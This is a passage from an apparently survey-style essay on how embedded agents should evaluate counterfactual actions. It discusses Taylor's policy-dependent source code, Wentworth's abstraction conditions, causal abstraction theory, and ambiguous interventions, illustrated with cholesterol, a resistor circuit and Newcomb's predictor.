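The two calculations use the same model with the same details missing, but the first favors A and the second makes the agent indifferent. The second also uses the fact that the act does not affect the factor, which the counts in the table do not show. The counts would be the same if a predictor examined the agent's decision procedure, paid 10 whenever it expected A, and was wrong a quarter of the time. Setting the procedure's output, as FDT does, would then give an expected payoff of 7.5 for A and 2.5 for B.

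Leaving out detail therefore gives the agent options, but it doesn't determine what the agent should hold fixed when comparing them. Leong's answer to the five-and-ten problem avoids this difficulty because the payoff there depends only on the act, so conditioning and intervening agree. In general, Leong wants to replace the agent's procedure with a similar one that gives the other output, and he acknowledges that he has not yet said which similarities to require. In the eight-state example, the values depend on that choice. They are 7.5 and 2.5 if the hidden factor changes to match the replacement's act, as it usually would, and both are 5 if the factor stays as it was.

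The same difficulty arises in List's later paper, when he turns from free will to counterfactuals. To judge whether inflation would have risen if the central bank had not raised interest rates, List rewinds economic history to a point where the bank could have acted differently, then asks what happens in the histories that branch off there. If several histories qualify, he needs a further criterion to choose among them, and he does not give one that works for every case. He considers preferring the latest possible branching point, but this sometimes gives the wrong answer. For example, if someone's bag had been stolen yesterday, this rule would place the theft just before midnight, when a crowded bus in the afternoon is more plausible.

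In the eight-state example, List's method holds the hidden factor fixed if the abstract history records it before the act. If the history omits the factor, either act can lead to either payoff, and the method gives no weights for averaging them. In this case, leaving out more detail makes the options harder to evaluate. A causal map of the kind Wentworth requires would solve this problem by showing that the act does not affect the factor, but the agent would need a source for that map.

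### Letting the source code vary

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), Jessica Taylor rejects logical counterfactuals. Her example is a robot that reads its source code and then takes action X, believing it could have taken Y. Later it runs the code on the same observations and gets X again, so its earlier belief seems to require a world in which the same code returns Y.

One of Taylor's alternatives is counterfactual nonrealism, which denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot is uncertain what it will do, and it compares actions using the "if" of formal logic. This closely resembles the criterion of consistency with what the agent knows, and Taylor describes problems with it. An observer with more computing power already knows what the robot will do, so for that observer every "if" statement about the action the robot won't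 take is trivially true. This makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. The robot can also become certain of its action too early, which makes the spurious proofs possible again.

Taylor prefers her other alternative, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y, it would have been running a different program, and it would have seen different code when it looked. The robot expects a different program for each policy, rather than forgetting its program as it does under erasure. A proof that the actual code returns X then doesn't show what would follow from Y, because the robot would not be running that code if it took Y. But what the robot sees can now depend on what it does afterward, so it has to give up the usual assumption that its observations depend only on its earlier actions.

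Demski objected in the comments that the worlds in which the agent runs a different program may be very unlike its own. He imagined an agent that has faced the five-and-ten problem many times and learned that going left always pays 10. The worlds where its program goes right anyway might be ones where this situation rarely arises, and going right might well pay 100 there. The agent would then go right for a payoff that isn't available in its own world. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to suppose that a known optimizer picks an obviously worse option, and that an agent imagining itself doing so should conclude that it is not a pure optimizer. Demski then found the approach more plausible, but he still expected it to run into the problem he had described.

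Another commenter suggested imagining a program identical to the actual one except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one way of carrying out her proposal. In the eight-state example, if this change leaves the hidden factor unchanged, both acts are worth 5. If a different program is evidence of a different origin, and so of a different hidden factor, the values are 7.5 and 2.5. Taylor expected her approach to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, which gives 7.5 and 2.5.

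## Whether a change in an abstract model has a definite meaning in the world

Wentworth's 2019 conditions require that a change in an agent's abstract model correspond to a change in the world. But one change in the model may correspond to many physical changes with different results, or to none. An agent with a good abstract model would then still have to work out what its counterfactuals refer to.

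### One change in the model, many in the world

According to the forum post *Why are counterfactuals elusive?*, physics defines one kind of counterfactual, in which we replace one chunk of atoms with another and keep applying the laws of physics. But people usually change "yesterday's weather" from sunny to rainy in their heads and work out how a picnic would have gone. If we made this change physically, by putting a rain cloud over the picnic, the guests would see a cloud appear from nowhere, which is not what people mean when they ask how the picnic would have gone in the rain.

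The post's other example is "What if Mr. Smith had won the last election?" If we change only the final count, someone may discover a counting error. If we change the votes, people will be surprised to have voted for Smith. If we change the voters' brains so that they prefer him, we have to make countless decisions about how to do it. Each version disturbs something that the person asking wanted to leave alone. The post concludes that the hard part of a theory of counterfactuals is matching our concepts to physical reality.

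It also sketches what a solution would allow. Given a probability distribution linking the states of a person's concepts to the states of the world, we could intervene on the concepts and ask which physical states fit the result. Because this treats the concepts as nodes in a causal graph, it would give physical meaning to a causal model the person already had. But the distribution might also contain many accidental details of how human brains evolved and learned, and then it would not yield a simple definition of counterfactuals.

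The effect of changing a person's total cholesterol can depend on which physical change is made. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In an invented example, a total of 200 could consist of 150 LDL and 50 HDL, or of 120 LDL and 80 HDL. If the risk is LDL minus HDL, it is 100 in the first case and 40 in the second. The question "What would the risk be if total cholesterol were 200?" therefore has no single answer. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, describe how this misled researchers. Some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite.

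Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention ambiguous when the value it sets does not determine the values of the underlying causes. In their hypothetical population, LDL and HDL are each high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. Setting the total to medium gives a 0.8 probability of heart disease if LDL is the high one, and 0.1 if HDL is. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so the same intervention can raise the risk by two thirds or cut it by four fifths. A randomized trial would produce a single number that depended on the drug or diet the researchers happened to use, and nothing in the trial would reveal that dependence.

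In a second version, heart disease depends only on the total, so a medium total always gives a probability of 0.3. But the effect on another disease, which only HDL causes, still depends on how the total changes. Whether an intervention is ambiguous therefore depends on the query. In effect, Wentworth's test for planning rules out interventions that are ambiguous for the query at hand.

Sometimes no physical state fits the change. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that we cannot raise total cholesterol while keeping the equations for all its components, because the components would no longer add up to the total. We have to disconnect at least one component from its equation, and the total doesn't determine which one.

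An embedded agent's own action is also a summary of many physical events. An agent might take the $10 because it runs a different program, or because a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. In the five-and-ten problem it gets $10 either way, so the intervention is not ambiguous. In the copy dilemma, however, "cooperate" is an ambiguous intervention. Suppose the agent and its copy both defect. The agent would have received 0 if it had cooperated because of a fault in its own circuits, but 3 if it had cooperated because the program they share was different. Causal decision theory and FDT resolve this ambiguity differently.

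### Changing first or abstracting first

Causal abstraction theory studies when one causal model is a valid simplification of another. Its central condition comes from Rubenstein and colleagues, and Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain it as two routes to the same place. On the first route, we make a change in the low-level model, compute the result and summarize it. On the second, we translate the change into the abstract model, make it there and compute the result. If τ summarizes states and ω translates interventions, then for every allowed low-level intervention i,

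τ(result of i in the low-level model) = result of ω(i) in the abstract model.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same equation. Total cholesterol does not satisfy it. Setting LDL and HDL to 150 and 50, or to 120 and 80, gives a total of 200 either way. The risk is 100 in the first case and 40 in the second, but the abstract model can assign only one risk to that total. A model that tracked LDL minus HDL would satisfy the equation for this risk, because 160 and 60 give the same result as 150 and 50.

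The condition can be used to test a proposed abstract model, but someone has to supply most of the test's inputs. Beckers and Halpern imagine 99 voters in three groups of 33 and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The abstract model keeps only each group's total and the winner. It works if the advertisements are the only things we may change. If we may also change the third voter's vote, it is unclear what change in the abstract model would correspond to that. Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as the ones "that we care about for some reason or other". They add that it is partly subjective which differences count as inessential.

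The condition excludes almost nothing if the list of allowed interventions is short enough. Beckers and Halpern show that two unrelated models can each count as a transformation of the other if each has one fixed starting state and no interventions are allowed. Their stricter definitions prevent this, partly by requiring that the way states are summarized determines how interventions translate.

Geiger and colleagues also require an alignment between the models, which assigns each abstract variable its own group of low-level variables and a rule for computing its value from theirs. Their definition then determines whether the abstract model is valid under that alignment. They apply the theory to artificial neural networks because researchers can measure and set every internal value of a network exactly. An embedded agent might be able to check a model of its own program in this way, but it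 has no low-level model of the rest of the world to check against.

When an intervention is ambiguous, modelers can specify how someone would carry it out. Rischel and Weichwald (2021) require this in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*. For example, a modeler might specify that doctors change total cholesterol only by prescribing diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, which reduces the abstract model's error. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) calls for an explicit probability distribution over the components. In the invented example, the risk at a total of 200 averages 70 if both mixtures are equally likely, and 94 if nine patients in ten have the more harmful one. The modeler must also specify whether the intervention cuts LDL and HDL off from their usual causes or only makes them add up to the right total.

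A commenter on *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth's review of Beckers and Halpern, gave an intuitive reason for weighting low-level changes by how likely they are. A model of room temperature doesn't need to handle someone freezing half the room and burning the other half so that the average stays the same. This is reasonable for rooms because we know how people usually heat them. But an agent that never takes an action has no record of how that action usually comes about.

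*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) doubts that many everyday variables would pass even a weak version of the condition. It gives the example of two averages, one of X₁ and X₂ and the other of Y₁ and Y₂, where X₁ affects Y₁ and Y₂ affects X₂. Raising the average of the Xs through X₁ changes the average of the Ys, but raising it through X₂ does not. Changing Y₂ also changes the average of the Xs, so neither average is simply the cause of the other. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) suggests that there may likewise be no adequate causal graph containing only total cholesterol and heart disease.

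Wentworth agreed with the basic idea that the two models should agree wherever both make a prediction. But he thought the narrowest definition, which sorts the low-level variables into fixed groups, was too rigid for fluids. A fluid model tracks the density and momentum at each location, but the particles at each location change over time. In what appears to be his own later comment, he concluded that the fluid model also fails a looser definition, and that this definition therefore applies more narrowly than he had thought. Engineers routinely use fluid models to plan successfully, so an abstract model can fail these definitions and still be useful for choosing actions.

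### Which variable to hold fixed

A counterfactual can also be ambiguous even when the agent knows all the probabilities and the change itself is clear, because the answer depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose someone guesses heads and a fair coin lands tails. How would it have landed if she had guessed tails? If we hold the coin fixed, it would still have landed tails. If we instead hold fixed whether her guess matched the coin, her guess would still have been wrong, so the coin would have landed heads.

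The second answer is silly, but the probabilities do not rule it out. The coin is independent of the guess, and so is the match, which has a probability of one half whatever she guesses. Given the guess and either the coin or the match, we can work out the other. We could hold the simpler variable fixed, but which one is simpler depends on our vocabulary. If "match" is a basic term, the coin's result becomes the compound one, "heads if the guess was heads and it matched, or if the guess was tails and it did not".

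A causal model of the toss settles the question, because the guess doesn't affect how the coin lands. An agent that is uncertain about the output of a computation may have no such model. Logical induction gives it joint probabilities for mathematical statements, but these don't determine which statements to hold fixed when it supposes that another is false.

Wentworth discussed how the world constrains the choice of causal model in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, using an example from another forum user. An engineer connects a 1 kΩ resistor to a supply that maintains 1 V, and says that the voltage causes a current of 1 mA. She then connects it to a source that maintains 1 mA, and says that the current causes a voltage of 1 V. The readings are the same in both circuits, but they respond differently to changes:

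| | Original circuit | Resistor replaced with 2 kΩ | Supply's setting doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voltage supply** | 1 V, 1 mA | 1 V, 0.5 mA | 2 V, 2 mA |
| **Current source** | 1 V, 1 mA | 2 V, 1 mA | 2 V, 2 mA |

Wentworth argues that the two causal models are correct for different circuits, and that anyone can check this by replacing the resistor. The apparent paradox comes from considering the resistor without the supply. One intervention in the table is also ambiguous. Setting the voltage across the resistor in the second circuit to 2 V gives a current of 1 mA if we do it by replacing the resistor, and 2 mA if we do it by turning the knob.

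Wentworth thinks it is mainly up to whoever makes a model to decide which counterfactual queries it should answer, but some sets of queries need far less information than others. In a circuit, a short description of each component's electrical properties is enough to answer a whole class of questions about voltage and current. Questions about a few voltages, the masses of some components and the remainder when the number of protons in a wire is divided by three each need different information. Wentworth calls the class of voltage and current questions natural, and says that natural classes favor particular abstract models, possibly including particular causal ones.

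When several people are guessing, this criterion favors holding the coin fixed, because a single variable for the coin works for all of them. If we instead hold fixed whether each guess matches the coin and change one person's guess, we get a contradiction, because the coin would have to land differently for her than for everyone else. The criterion works here because we want one model to answer questions about all the guessers. It gives less guidance to an agent that asks a single question about its own action.

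Other papers emphasize the choices that remain. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* (2024) counts a variable as good if every low-level way of bringing it about has the same effect. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that specifying a variable differently changes the causal question, and that the mathematics of causal models gives no guidance on which question to ask.

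### Counterfactuals that rest on other counterfactuals

Wentworth called the queries about the resistor physically grounded because we can replace the resistor and see what happens. A commenter objected to the word "can", arguing that unless someone actually replaces the resistor, Wentworth is explaining one counterfactual with another. Wentworth replied that this was basically the right argument and that counterfactuals do ultimately belong to the map. He thought this left much less room for subjectivity than it seems to, because a map has to match the territory to be useful, and a map that matches is useful for a wide variety of goals. He compared counterfactuals to probabilities, which the world constrains in the same way.

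Another commenter suggested that turning a knob is a natural intervention only for creatures like us. Wentworth thought the preference for such interventions was more universal, because if someone left the circuit in the woods, animals would sometimes bump the knob and the weather would change the resistance. But he doubted that "which counterfactuals actually happen sometimes" should be the fundamental criterion. That criterion also wouldn't help with actions that an agent never takes.

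One commenter wanted to drop counterfactuals and ask only what will happen if we do something in a similar setup in the future. Wentworth answered with the example of parents who are going to pay a kidnapper's ransom. To decide to pay, they need beliefs about what would happen if they refused. But they and the kidnapper are made of atoms and, for Wentworth's purposes, deterministic, so the parents will never refuse, and calling refusal a possible future doesn't tell them what it would lead to.

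Chris Leong, who proposed erasure, also treats counterfactuals as part of our map of the world. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals* he argues that people construct them because they are useful, and that evolution shaped us to keep them tied to reality. He later argued that any answer to what counterfactuals are and why we want them is circular. For example, to call counterfactuals useful is to say that we would do worse without them, which is itself a counterfactual.

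*Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* replies that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and the causal structure of the world determines which survive. Selection for results therefore favors organisms that reason causally. This process doesn't require anyone to evaluate a counterfactual, so it explains without circularity where causal maps come from. The explanation does not show that such a map is right about any particular untaken action, because selection acts only on what organisms actually do.

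### Thermostats and predictors

The causal structure of an abstract model can also differ from the physical one. An abstract model can represent a thermostat with one arrow from the knob to the room's temperature. Physically, there is a feedback loop in which the thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the target and adjusts the heating. Wentworth thinks the simple model is still correct in a meaningful sense. It predicts that turning the knob will change the temperature in the long run, and that warming the room some other way won't move the knob. A model in which the later temperature causes someone to turn the knob would be wrong.

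Wentworth warned that a system containing a controller or an embedded map can behave as if it had a different causal structure. He conjectured that an abstract causal model can match a physical one in only two ways. Either it groups physical variables whose arrows already line up, or something like a controller makes the system behave as if they did.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a computer estimates a quantity X from the background conditions that determine it. If the estimate is accurate enough, the computer seems to be reading X directly, and an abstract model can include an arrow from X to the estimate. The model is then wrong about what happens if someone changes X alone, because the estimate stays the same. He notes that we can fix this by translating "change X" in the abstract model as "change both X and the estimate" in the physical one.

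The predictor in Newcomb's problem works like this computer, with the agent's choice as X. Suppose an agent is going to take only the box with the million, and asks what it would get if it also took the $1,000. The answer is $1,001,000 if the translation changes only the agent's choice, and $1,000 if it changes the prediction too. Under either translation, an agent could claim that its map corresponds to the territory.

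Beckers and Halpern discuss two models with the same variables, one in which X₁ causes X₂ and one in which the two are independent. Suppose the only intervention we allow in the second model is setting both variables to the same value, and we translate this as setting X₁ in the first. Each model then counts as a transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern reject this because they think models with the same states should also have the same interventions. Their stricter definition would rule out a translation that implicitly changes the prediction along with the choice. But a modeler could merge the choice and the prediction into one variable, much as Wentworth draws one boundary around two copies of a program, and setting that variable would explicitly change both. We can use the theory to check each of these models, but it doesn't determine which variable the agent should regard itself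 as setting.

Wentworth also describes a system that can often detect an intervention on itself. Several accurate instruments measure the same quantity, and a detector checks whether they agree. If someone sets one instrument by hand, it will probably disagree with the others and set off the detector. A model that contains such a detector has to represent the reaction to the intervention as well as the intended effect.

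### Wentworth's later search for natural variables

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth said natural abstractions had been his main focus for the past few years. He was working on natural latents, a mathematical tool for identifying which structures in an environment are natural abstractions. He still argued that confusion about embedded agency comes down to abstraction. His examples were how to recognize in a physical simulation that something is making copies of itself, how someone's preferences about a tree can be about the actual tree when "the tree" is a variable in her own model, and how concepts can still apply after the underlying theory of physics changes. None of these examples was about counterfactuals or decision theory, but the tree example raises the same question of matching concepts to reality as the election does.

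Wentworth argues in the same post that "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", meaning that the subject matter determines which variables are good, and that researchers who pick them without investigating will get poor results. This opposes the view that causal variables are irreducibly subjective. If he is right, an agent could discover which physical changes correspond to a change in its concepts, at least where many different learners would arrive at the same concepts.

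One of Wentworth's experiments shows how hard this may be. He looked for a simple probabilistic model embedded in biologists' equations for how *E. coli* move toward or away from chemicals. The results were extremely unstable numerically, because the match between the model and the equations was badly underspecified. He concluded that the usual definitions of an embedded agent leave out constraints that people rely on intuitively, and suggested that one such constraint may require the variables in an agent's model to correspond to real things around it. This would help to identify the agent's model, but it wouldn't by itself determine whether the agent should hold a predictor's forecast fixed when it considers acting differently.
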